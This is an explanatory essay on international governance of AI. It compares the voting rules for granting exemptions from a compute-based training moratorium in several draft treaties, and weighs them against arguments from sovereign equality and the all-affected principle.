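# Equal votes or votes weighted by compute: who should decide exemptions from an AI training moratorium

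## Exemptions from a training moratorium and the states that would vote on them

An AI training moratorium is an international agreement that forbids AI training runs above a stated size or capability. No such agreement is in force. Supporters want one because they think companies are building powerful AI systems faster than researchers are learning to control them. Almost any moratorium would need exemptions, which permit a named training run, or a class of runs, that the agreement would otherwise forbid. Somebody would have to rule on each request. Every member state could have one vote, or votes could be weighted by computing power, so that the states with the most AI chips have the most say. The choice matters because the states most likely to ask for exemptions also hold most of the chips.

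Suppose a moratorium is in force and the United States has joined it. An American company wants to train a model with five times the computation the limit allows, and it gives safety research as the reason. Its researchers have a method for detecting deceptive answers that works on small models, and they want to find out whether it works on a large one. The US government files the request on the company's behalf, which makes the United States the applicant state. It offers to keep the finished model inside one guarded data centre, to sell no access to it, and to let foreign inspectors watch the training run.

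Every country gains if the method works, but a run that goes badly may harm countries outside the United States too. Whatever the company has promised, it will end up owning a model stronger than any its competitors are allowed to build. Most of the voting states could not check the technical case themselves. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) describes regulators in Southeast Asia who cannot evaluate a frontier model at all. The government best able to check the American claims is probably China's, which is also the applicant's main rival.

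### Training runs and compute thresholds

Training sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers its behaviour depends on. A computer feeds the model huge amounts of data and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch. A frontier training run aims to match or beat the most capable existing models and can use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

The usual measure of a run's size is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP/s, with the "per second", measures the speed of a machine, and the two are easy to mix up.) The arithmetic is simple:

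total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak actually achieved × seconds

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts xAI's Colossus, the leading machine of March 2025, at 200,000 chips and a peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. They assume that training achieves about 40% of the peak, or 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about two weeks. If the moratorium's limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the American company's run would be 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and would keep all of Colossus busy for about ten weeks.

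A compute threshold is set in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it places extra duties on the developer. A moratorium would prohibit training runs above such a threshold. This approach is attractive because inspectors can estimate the size of a run before it starts, from the chips and the planned duration, whereas testers can't measure a model's abilities until the model exists.

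The FLOP threshold is still crude, and it becomes outdated as hardware improves. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a run that took two weeks on the best machine of one year would take about six days on the best machine of the next. A FLOP count also doesn't show what a run is for, which is the main reason a moratorium needs exemptions.

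### What exemptions would be for

Safety research has the most obvious claim to an exemption. A common argument for a moratorium is that it buys time to learn how to control advanced AI, and some of that research may require experiments on large models. A ban without exceptions could stop this research. However, an applicant can later put a large model trained for research to other uses.

A model built for medicine or another narrow use, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or next week's weather, may need a great deal of computation yet be unable to write software or plan a cyberattack. How often such models would need an exemption depends on the compute limit. The protein model ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It would need no exemption under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would under a limit of 10²³, as would many other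 scientific projects. A strict moratorium would therefore give the body that grants exemptions far more work and power than a loose one.

Negotiators can settle a whole class of exemptions once by writing it into a treaty. Arms control has a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets states make small quantities of the most dangerous agents on its lists for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. Negotiators cannot do this for the American request, because its merits depend on the details of one experiment. The voting rule matters most for requests like this.

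### Developer states and everyone else

A developer state has at least one company or laboratory that trains AI models at the frontier, and all other states are non-developer states. On a strict reading, the only developer states are the United States and China. A looser reading might add France, for Mistral, and perhaps Britain, where the American-owned Google DeepMind has its headquarters, along with a few others whose companies train large models some way behind the leaders. The boundary is a matter of judgement, but on any reasonable count more than 180 of the UN's 193 member states are non-developer states.

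These countries otherwise have little in common. They include Germany and Japan, which have their own supercomputers and research institutes, and countries with no relevant hardware. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites an Oxford analysis in which only 32 countries host data centres fit for advanced AI development and more than 150 host none. Africa and South America have almost no such centres. In the same analysis, American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

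The most quoted figures on computing power come from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 40 experts. Its preliminary report of July 2026 puts the United States' share of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers at about three-quarters and China's at roughly 15%, according to TNW's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). Syed Akbaruddin, a former Indian ambassador to the UN, repeated these figures in the Hindustan Times as shares of the "top 500" machines and put the rest of the world at 10%.

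These numbers match those Pilz and colleagues published in April 2025 and very probably come from there. If so, "top 500" is misleading, because the dataset contains the systems the researchers could find, not the world's 500 largest. They searched company announcements, existing lists and the web, and kept every system that had at least 1% of the leading machine's performance when it started up. This gave them about 500 systems for 2019 to 2025, which they estimate cover between 10% and 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The sample includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. The researchers warn that adding a single system can shift the distribution noticeably, and they are unsure whether an apparent Chinese peak of 40% in early 2022 was real. They still think the shares by country are broadly right, having checked them against other data, and the American lead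 is wide enough that moderate errors would not remove it.

The figures are also old for this field, since they describe March 2025. Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the dataset, gives the same shares for May 2025. An undated recount of its data on the small site Visuals for Humans, *Compute Power by Geography*, puts the United States at 77.6% and China at 10.8%. The performance of the leading machines was doubling every nine months. At that pace they would be about five times as powerful by December 2026, so most of the computing power in use by then would be newer than the count. Pilz and colleagues expect that country shares "may change dramatically". The shares of three-quarters and 15% are therefore best read as approximate.

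The dataset records where machines are located, which doesn't establish who owns or uses them, since customers abroad can rent many of them over the internet. Companies owned about 80% of the capacity in 2025, up from less than 40% in 2019. A government would usually apply for an exemption on behalf of a private firm, as in the American example. How to credit a state with computing power is also disputed.

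Even rough figures show how much the voting rule matters. In an assembly of all 193 UN members with equal votes, the United States would have about 0.5% of the votes and would need 96 other states to reach a majority. If votes were weighted by the computing power in this dataset, it would have about 75% of them and could approve its own request even if every other member opposed it.

### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

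The UN's AI bodies are new and can only advise. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence (AP, 2026). Given this objection to a panel that only writes reports, the United States would have to reverse its policy before asking any international body for permission to train a model.

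China has been building its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement to establish it, with its seat in Shanghai. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. China is the only developer state among them. The official summary, China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), includes the phrase "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits" but no voting rule. Akbaruddin called the structure unclear and doubted that membership would give developing countries much control over the agenda.

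A third initiative came from governments other than the two powers. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier AI models, endorsed by 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Of the proposals under discussion in 2026, this comes closest to a body that might one day handle exemptions. But the call does not create an institution or specify a threshold, and the Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the signatories did not include Britain, France or the two developer states, the United States and China.

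The two developer states disagreed openly in the UN Security Council that month. *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), from the Russian outlet CNews, reports that the American representative rejected global governance of AI development while the Chinese side called for limits and close cooperation. The two states have nevertheless agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to an American announcement reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). Talks between two governments don't require a voting rule, and the other 191 UN member states have no part in what the two settle.

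The latest test of opinion was a November vote on a Russian draft resolution in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and gives each UN member one vote. The draft supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, opposes the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies, and excludes military uses. It passed 79 to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) gives 42. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The United States, the European Union and Britain objected, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections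 were mainly procedural. The full Assembly was to take up the draft in December.

The committee was not voting on a moratorium, and several governments had procedural complaints that would not apply to one, but the count gives some idea of how much a voting rule can decide. With equal votes and a simple majority, the side that included China won. Under the two-thirds rule that the UN Charter sets for the Assembly's most important questions, the draft would have needed 91 votes and failed. If votes had been proportional to computing power, the United States would have defeated it alone. Alliances also shifted, as the European governments that had outvoted the United States in February sided with it nine months later.

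Zambia abstained because, as its delegate pointed out, nobody had secured the money for developing and least developed countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. In any equal vote, a state that cannot pay for a delegation, let alone for engineers to read an application, would have little to base its vote on.

None of these bodies can forbid a training run, so none can grant an exemption. No state has ever voted on one, and the only rules to examine are in draft agreements that researchers and advocacy groups have written.

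## How draft AI agreements assign the exemption vote

At least three published proposals have voting rules that could settle a request like the American one. A draft treaty from September 2025 would put the request to a council of 15 governments with one vote each. An agreement that the same institute published two months later would leave the decision to a technical body and let the United States or China veto it. A January 2026 plan for a joint AI project would weight votes by investment, giving the United States 52% of them.

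No government has adopted any of these proposals, so they are much better evidence of how people who have thought about international control of AI would divide the power than of what states would sign. The idea of limiting training compute by treaty is a little older. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) appeared after António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had spoken in favour of an AI organisation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

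### Fifteen votes and no veto

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued for this halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). The institute's technical governance team drafted a treaty to go with the book, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

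MIRI's *Article IV* bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The American company's run of 5 × 10²⁶ would be 500 times the limit, and the protein model ESM3 would be right at it. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. A state must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and hand over the training code. If the treaty's agency doesn't answer within 30 days, the run can go ahead, although the agency may extend its review as often as it likes.

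Under MIRI's draft agreement, any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP needs an exemption, called a "carveout". The agency's Executive Council can grant one by a two-thirds vote for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology or other activities that the Director-General considers safe.

MIRI's *Article III* gives this council 15 seats. Five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. A conference of all the treaty's parties, each with one vote, elects the other ten by region. Every council member has one vote and none has a veto.

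If all 15 members vote, an exemption needs ten votes to pass and six to block. The ten elected members could therefore grant one even if all five permanent members, including both developer states, opposed it. The United States would need nine other governments to support its own request, and China would need five others to join it in voting against that request to defeat it.

MIRI leaves the division of elected seats among regions to an annex. If the annex copied the Security Council's current pattern, Africa, Asia and Latin America would hold seven of the ten elected seats. Voting together, they could block any exemption but could not grant one on their own.

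These counts assume that two-thirds means two-thirds of the whole council, which Article IV does not settle. For some other decisions, the treaty counts only members present and voting. If that rule applied here, seven votes would be enough at a meeting of ten, the minimum for a quorum. A walkout by the five permanent members would then make the request easier to pass, because the ten elected members would still have a quorum and could approve it even if three of them voted against it.

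The Director-General is a further check, at least for activities that Article IV doesn't list by name. But the council appoints and recalls the Director-General by the same two-thirds majority, so a coalition with enough votes to grant an exemption can also replace a Director-General who opposes it.

If an applicant falls short of ten votes, the agency's staff can still propose a higher limit for everyone, which the council can approve by a simple majority, eight of 15 votes. A coalition would therefore need fewer votes to loosen the whole moratorium than to exempt one project. The staff might refuse to make the proposal, and a higher limit would also apply to the applicant's rivals, but the lower threshold looks like an oversight. Another apparent oversight concerns a state that discovers an illegal run on its territory. The state must halt the run and may resume it "with approval from"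 the agency, but Article IV doesn't specify a vote for that approval.

Gaps like these are unsurprising. In MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and they offer the text as an illustration for real negotiators to rework. But once the treaty was in force, the voting rule would be very hard to change, because that takes an amendment and any single party can defeat one by refusing it. One party could therefore stop the United States from converting the council to weighted voting, or non-developer states from giving themselves more seats.

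The rule is also less equal than one vote per member suggests. At any given time, most non-developer states would have no seat and would influence exemptions only through the annual elections for five of the ten elected seats. The draft does not bar members from voting on their own requests, so the five permanent members would always have a vote on theirs, while Japan or Brazil would have one only while serving on the council.

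Even council members might have little information when they vote on an exemption. The agency may not share information about declared runs unless it finds a violation, and the draft doesn't specify what the 15 governments would see before voting. A government without its own experts might have to rely mostly on the Director-General's opinion.

### A veto for Washington and Beijing

In November 2025 the same team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and much of the book treaty's wording, but its Executive Council begins with only two members, the United States and China.

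The Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, can grant exemptions without a council vote, for the same kinds of activity as in the book treaty. An exemption stands unless Washington or Beijing, the council's two members, vetoes it, and the agreement sets no deadline for a veto. Under the book treaty, an exemption needs the support of at least ten governments. Washington and Beijing also choose the technical body's Director-General by consensus, so neither would face a chief official whose appointment it had opposed.

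Under a separate rule, any run above 10²² FLOP in any member country needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present at the training site. Either inspector can withhold approval or demand changes. They also check that the run uses only training methods on an approved list. As drafted, the rule also covers exempt runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. China could therefore stop the American company's experiment by vetoing the exemption or, if the exemption were granted, by having its inspector withhold approval.

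The lower limit applies even to work far from the frontier. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A Brazilian university with a modest cluster could easily need two foreign officials' consent for a single experiment. Under the book treaty, it would need only the agency's consent, and 30 days without a reply would count as consent.

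The authors' main reason is the distribution of power. They argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that both will have outsized influence whatever its terms. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also want rule changes to require agreement from only a few governments, because AI develops quickly and the technical body may need to act fast. Neither power trusts the other, so each will want its own people to do the checking. Requiring consensus between the two should also make the limits harder to loosen under short-term pressure.

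These are good reasons for the United States and China to want a veto over each other, but weaker reasons for either to have a veto over a Brazilian experiment, which the agency's own inspectors could check, as they would under the book treaty. The vetoes also protect third countries only while the two powers disagree. If both wanted exemptions, they could let each other's through, and nobody else could stop them.

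The agreement also depends on states that have no vote. The authors estimate that if the two powers stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect nearly every state to join even without a vote, to gain security and access to AI infrastructure and to avoid economic sanctions. That is a guess about politics, and the voting rules themselves give a reluctant state no reason to join.

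Other parties do get some rights:

- The council may invite selected parties to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they cannot vote.
- Any party can raise a suspected violation and request an inspection, which goes ahead only if both council members agree.
- Any party can recommend an amendment, which the council is free to ignore. The council's own amendments take effect once its members agree, even if every other party objects.
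- All parties can attend a review conference every three years.

In one draft, only council members pay for the regular budget, so states without a seat save money. The book treaty charges all parties on a scale derived from the UN's. In both drafts a state can leave with a year's notice, but it must first give up its larger chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

Scher and colleagues leave the council's membership to negotiation and expect that other states with significant power, or with particular leverage over AI development, may join. Both existing members would have to agree to any enlargement, and each new member would be able to veto any exemption. States that mainly want to stop dangerous runs might welcome the additional vetoes, but each one would make it harder for a state to get a medical model approved. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the bilateral form, with other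 nations joining later, and leaves the power to modify the agreement with the council.

### Votes in proportion to investment

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, has the opposite aim. It proposes that a group of mostly democratic governments together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. He describes the note as work in progress that he doesn't plan to take further.

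Members vote according to their equity, the share of the project they own. The United States holds 52%, and eight other founding members hold 15% between them: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Another 10% is for all countries that respect the project's limits on outside training, half of it split equally and half by population. Later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23%, but companies get no votes.

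The United States has 52% of the votes, so it can make ordinary decisions alone, since they take a simple majority. A major decision, such as when to release a model, takes two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States can block any major decision, and so can any four of the other founders, however small their shares. All nine founders together hold 67% of the equity, barely over two-thirds, so if even one disagreed, the others would normally need votes from outside the group.

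The founders' separate vote could prevent the United States from deciding alone. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The American 52% would then be worth 67.5% of the votes, enough to meet a two-thirds threshold without help, unless the project reassigned the missing votes to other countries. MacAskill gives the American share as 52% of votes and doesn't discuss this case. Under the main text of the proposal, five other founders would still have to agree. The plain-English treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes, which could let the United States decide everything by itself.

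The clause closest to an exemption, also in the appendix, lets a member train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only if the project approves and can verify that the model isn't gaining the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. That limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and the American company's run would be half of it, so it would need no approval. If the company later wanted a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, the approval would appear to be an ordinary decision, since Forethought's list of major decisions doesn't include it. The United States could then approve its own company's request with its own votes. Such approvals could count as "enforcement", which is on the list, only on a generous reading.

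MacAskill defends the 52% as necessary for American participation. The United States already dominates AI, and he thinks the most likely alternative to an international project is a project the country runs alone or with its companies. An international project would at least give partners a say over the most important decisions. He concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The reserved equity does little to change this. If every country qualified, an equal split of 5% would give each about 0.03%, and adding the population-based share would bring even India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, to only about 0.9%.

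A joint development project is an imperfect model for a prohibition. Investors in a company usually vote in proportion to what they put in, because they stand to lose their money if it fails. A moratorium has no capital to raise and no profits to share. An exemption exposes other countries to a risk they haven't chosen, and the size of a state's investment doesn't measure that risk. A joint project also fails if its members can't agree on anything, whereas a moratorium stays in place if its members can't agree on an exemption.

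MacAskill leaves China out of the project's founding group because he assumes the United States would not accept China as a member. The project could start without China, but a moratorium without China would leave one of the two developer states free to train.

Parts of this design could still work for a moratorium. The biggest decisions would need the support of six of the nine founders, so a large power could hold most of the votes without being able to settle those decisions alone. MacAskill would also use means other than votes to hold the United States to the bargain. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, so that unlocking it would require at least two-thirds of them. A moratorium could put similar conditions on an exempt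 training run, so that a partner that had lost the vote might still be able to switch the machines off.

### The rules side by side

The table is based on each proposal as written, with full attendance. Forethought has two rows because its proposal uses different rules for approving a member's own training run and for the project's major decisions.

| Proposal | Who decides | Threshold | Who can block | Does the applicant vote? |
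|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, treaty published with the book | 15 council members, one vote each | 10 of 15 votes, with a safety finding by the Director-General | Any six members | Yes, if it has a seat |
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body, under a US and Chinese veto | The body's approval and no veto | The United States or China | Only the United States and China have a say, including on their own requests |
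| Forethought, major decisions | Member states, by equity | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders (appendix: two-thirds of votes only) | The United States, any four founders, or states with more than a third of votes | Yes |
| Forethought, a member's own run above 10²⁷ FLOP | Member states, by equity | More than half of votes | The United States | Yes |

None of these proposals gives every member state a vote on each exemption, and none weights votes by compute. The book treaty comes closest to equal votes because all parties help elect its council. Intelsat for AGI is the nearest to compute weighting, but it gives the United States 52% of the votes, while the country's share of compute would give it about three-quarters.

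The drafts differ widely in how much an applicant's own vote counts. Under the book treaty, the United States would need ten votes, including its own. Under the agreement with China, China could block a training run that the United States had approved. In Intelsat for AGI, the American vote alone would be enough to approve an American company's run.

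## Sovereign equality and the claim of affected states

Under all of these drafts, most non-developer states would have no vote on the American request, or a vote too small to matter. People who think those states deserve more usually appeal to sovereign equality, the principle that states have the same legal standing whatever their size or power. Others argue that because a training run could do harm abroad, the people a decision affects should have a say in it. Speeches often combine the two arguments, although they rest on different premises and support different voting rules. Sovereign equality treats Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same as India, with about 1.46 billion, while an argument based on affected people has to take the number of people into account.

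### What sovereign equality covers

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015) trace the idea back through Hugo Grotius, Samuel Pufendorf and other early writers on international law, and call it an axiom of the modern legal system. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel gave its best-known statement in 1758, writing that "a dwarf is as much a man as a giant" and that a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom. International lawyers treat this passage as a major statement of the modern doctrine, according to *Vattel & Bodin* (2023), a short essay by a scholar of sovereignty.

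Vattel derived the equality of states from the equality of people. In the text that the National Constitution Center reprints, he reasons that nations consist of people who are naturally free and independent, so nations resemble free persons living together with no government above them. When he published this in 1758, there was no organisation in which nations could vote. His comparison is a good reason for a court not to favour a large state over a small one, but it doesn't settle how many votes each should have in a body they set up together.

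Lawyers and diplomats use "sovereign equality" for at least three things:

- **Equality before the law.** A court applies the same rules to Tuvalu as to the United States.
- **Equal freedom to refuse.** No treaty binds a state that hasn't accepted it, however small the state.
- **An equal vote.** Inside an organisation, every member's vote counts the same.

The usual argument for equal votes on exemptions moves from equality before the law to an equal vote:

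1. All states have the same legal standing.
2. Parties with the same legal standing are entitled to equal votes in any body that decides for them.
3. Every member of a moratorium should therefore have one vote on exemptions.

Premise 2 is the doubtful one. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen examined it in *The Principle of Sovereign Equality of States as a Basis for International Organization* (1944), while the Allies were planning the UN. He pointed out that states don't have identical rights and duties, since a state with a coast has some that a landlocked state lacks. Equality before the law means that states in the same circumstances have the same rights and duties, and the law determines which circumstances count. On this view, a treaty could give more votes to states with more people, money or chips, as long as it applied the rule impartially to every member. Company law already works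 this way, since a judge treats two shareholders alike even if one has a thousand times as many votes as the other.

Kelsen distinguished equality from the rule that no treaty binds a state without its consent, and he traced that rule to the autonomy of states. A state can use its autonomy to accept majority decisions, or even to join a treaty that gives it no seat on the governing organ. A state that insisted strictly on its autonomy would demand much more than one vote in 193. Diplomatic conferences in the nineteenth century usually required unanimity, so even the smallest participating state could block a decision. Majority voting removes that protection from every state, even when all votes are equal.

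The UN's texts fit Kelsen's reading. The Charter's drafters wrote a separate clause, Article 18(1), to give each member one vote in the General Assembly, and they would hardly have needed it if Article 2(1) already implied equal votes. They also gave five states a veto in the Security Council. In 1970 the Assembly restated the principle of sovereign equality in its Friendly Relations Declaration. Koskenniemi and Kari (2020) begin *Sovereign Equality* by asking why a principle already in the Charter needed restating. The declaration lists six elements of sovereign equality, including legal equality, territorial integrity and the freedom to choose a political system, but it does not list an equal vote.

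In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the international lawyer Gerry Simpson separates equality in court from "legislative equality", an equal part in making the law. He argues that since 1815 great powers have repeatedly written privileges for themselves into international law alongside the principle that all states are equal, an arrangement he calls "legalised hegemony". Weighted votes on exemptions would therefore break no settled rule of international law, but this history doesn't show that they would be fair.

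Sovereign equality still gives non-developer states something to bargain with. If a moratorium had no exemption clause, then under Article 57 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties the parties could suspend the ban for the United States only with the consent of all of them, so Tuvalu alone could block the suspension. A state that accepts an exemption clause gives up this veto and can reasonably ask for a vote in return. But sovereign equality also leaves the United States free to stay out of the treaty unless its vote counts for more.

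### Whether a state can complain about a rule it accepted

A government that dislikes weighted votes doesn't have to ratify them. If it does, a defender of the rule can say that it knew the terms and hasn't been wronged. This is convincing in some cases. If Canada joined Forethought's AGI project knowing that the United States would hold 52% of the votes, it could hardly complain when the United States used them.

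Consent counts for less when a state would be penalized for refusing. If a government joined the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues because it wanted to avoid economic sanctions, its consent would show only that it preferred joining to being punished, and it could prefer that even if the terms were very unfair.

The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey make a similar point about private associations in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). They doubt that voluntary entry can justify every distribution of power inside an association, especially one that is hard to leave. Their examples are people whom poverty pushes into bad jobs and employees who would lose a great deal by quitting. They acknowledge that a libertarian who values the freedom to enter any arrangement above other interests would disagree. The comparison with states is loose, since even a small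 state has lawyers and allies and can negotiate as part of a bloc. But a small state facing sanctions has a choice much like the poor worker's.

The argument from consent is also weak because a country can't avoid the danger by staying out of a moratorium. A country that declines to invest in a fund loses nothing if the fund collapses, but if somebody stole the American company's model and used it for cyberattacks, the damage could reach Tuvalu whether or not Tuvalu had ratified. Ratification explains why a state must obey the treaty's rules, but not why people in a state that never ratified should bear a risk that other governments approved. Even where a government did ratify, some of the people who bear the risk had no say in choosing that government.

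Defenders of weighted votes reply that without a moratorium, the company could train the model without asking anyone. Even with almost no voting power, a small state is safer with the ban, and if the United States would join on no other terms, insisting on an equal vote could leave everybody worse off. This is a strong reason for the small state to sign, but it doesn't give the United States a moral right to the larger vote. The small state's negotiators still have good reason to seek better terms if they can get them without losing American membership.

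### The argument from affected interests

The other case for giving non-developer states a vote is that the risk crosses borders. As Fung and Gray (2024) put it in *The All-Affected Principle*, if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it.

The political theorist Robert Goodin took the principle furthest in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argued that nobody can say in advance whom a decision will affect, because that depends on which option the voters choose, and the options depend on who sets the agenda. He concluded that everyone whose interests any possible decision might affect should have a vote. In principle, this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost every question.

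This result is awkward for many purposes, since it would give Brazilians a vote on parking in Oslo. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critical study, accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one and concludes that the principle can then no longer do its original job of drawing the boundaries of democratic units. The result is far less awkward for frontier training runs, because the possible harm is worldwide and a global moratorium would already have governments from every region as members.

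Goodin's argument concerns who should vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also address how much each vote should count, and argue that power should be proportional to stakes. A person's stake in a decision is how much the choice between the available options affects their interests. Interests here are broad, closer to how well a life goes than to money, and feeling strongly about an issue doesn't entitle anyone to extra votes. On their view, one person, one vote is the right rule for national elections because citizens' stakes in them are roughly equal, and people with nothing at stake should have no vote.

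Applied to exemptions, the argument runs as follows:

1. People whose interests a collective decision affects should have a say in it.
2. Their say should be larger when they have more at stake.
3. A frontier training run that goes wrong could harm people in any country.
4. The gains from an exempted run go first to the applicant.
5. People in non-developer states therefore have a stake in exemptions, and much of that stake is exposure to risk.
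6. Governments are the only practical channel through which those people can take part in the decision.
7. Non-developer states should therefore have votes on exemptions, in proportion to their people's stakes.

Premise 2 has the most elaborate defence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it follows from respect for persons, since people with much to lose can fairly resent being outvoted by people who barely notice the result. They also appeal to autonomy, a person's control over their own life. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, illustrate this with three voters and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one voter, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If votes are weighted by how much each proposal affects the voter, all three pass and each voter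 gets the proposal that matters most to them.

The remaining support is a small theorem. Suppose the voters have to choose between option x and option y. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give person i this many votes:

weight of person i = | f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y)) |

Iᵢ(x) measures how well option x serves person i's interests. The function f can give more weight to a gain for a badly-off person than to an equal gain for a well-off one. Each vote is weighted by the size of the voter's gain or loss. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the side with more total weight wins, so its total gain exceeds the other side's total loss.

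A hypothetical vote among five countries shows how this differs from equal voting (f is left out for simplicity). The applicant would gain 5 units from an exemption, and two allies that will receive the research would gain 1 each. Two other countries would each lose 6 because of the added risk. With equal votes, the request passes three to two, although the losses total 12 and the gains 7. With votes weighted by stakes, it fails 12 to 7. The countries still have to vote because the weights show only how much each has at stake, not which side it will take.

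### Disagreements about what is at stake

No agency could measure stakes this precisely, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer the rule as a guideline for when people know the stakes roughly. Even the rough stakes of a training run are in dispute. Suppose a run had one chance in a million of killing everyone on Earth. The expected number of deaths would be about 8,200, including 1,460 in India, 350 in the United States and a hundredth of one death in Tuvalu. Everyone would face the same danger wherever they lived. If the chance were zero, the stakes would be the ordinary gains and losses from research and competition, many of which fall on developer states and their companies.

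A government that considers the catastrophic risk imaginary can therefore accept that affected people deserve a say but deny that people in Tuvalu have much at stake. But it would be odd for such a government to have joined a moratorium, since that risk is one of the main reasons for having one.

The applicant can also claim to have the largest stake, because a refusal might cost its company billions of dollars. Angell and Huseby argue that the amount of money is a poor guide to the strength of an interest. In their example, a few poor people who could lose a place central to their traditional way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with one investment among many. By the same reasoning, people elsewhere who could die in a serious accident have more at stake than shareholders who would lose money on a delayed product. This argument is weaker when the exemption is for a medical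 model. If the model would save lives, refusing the exemption harms patients in many countries, who have as good a claim to be heard as the people worried about an accident.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let stakes count for more when the people concerned are badly off, which could mean more votes per head for poor countries. Angell and Huseby object that this builds one theory of justice into the voting rule before anyone has voted on it. They also fear that someone barely affected by a decision could count as much as someone whose life plans depend on it. This second objection seems to rest on a misreading, because the theorem weights each person by the difference between two outcomes for that person. Someone barely affected therefore gets very little weight, unless the priority given to the badly off is extreme. The objection about theories of justice is harder to answer, especially in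 a treaty, because governments that disagree about what rich countries owe to poor ones would have to settle that question before they could count votes.

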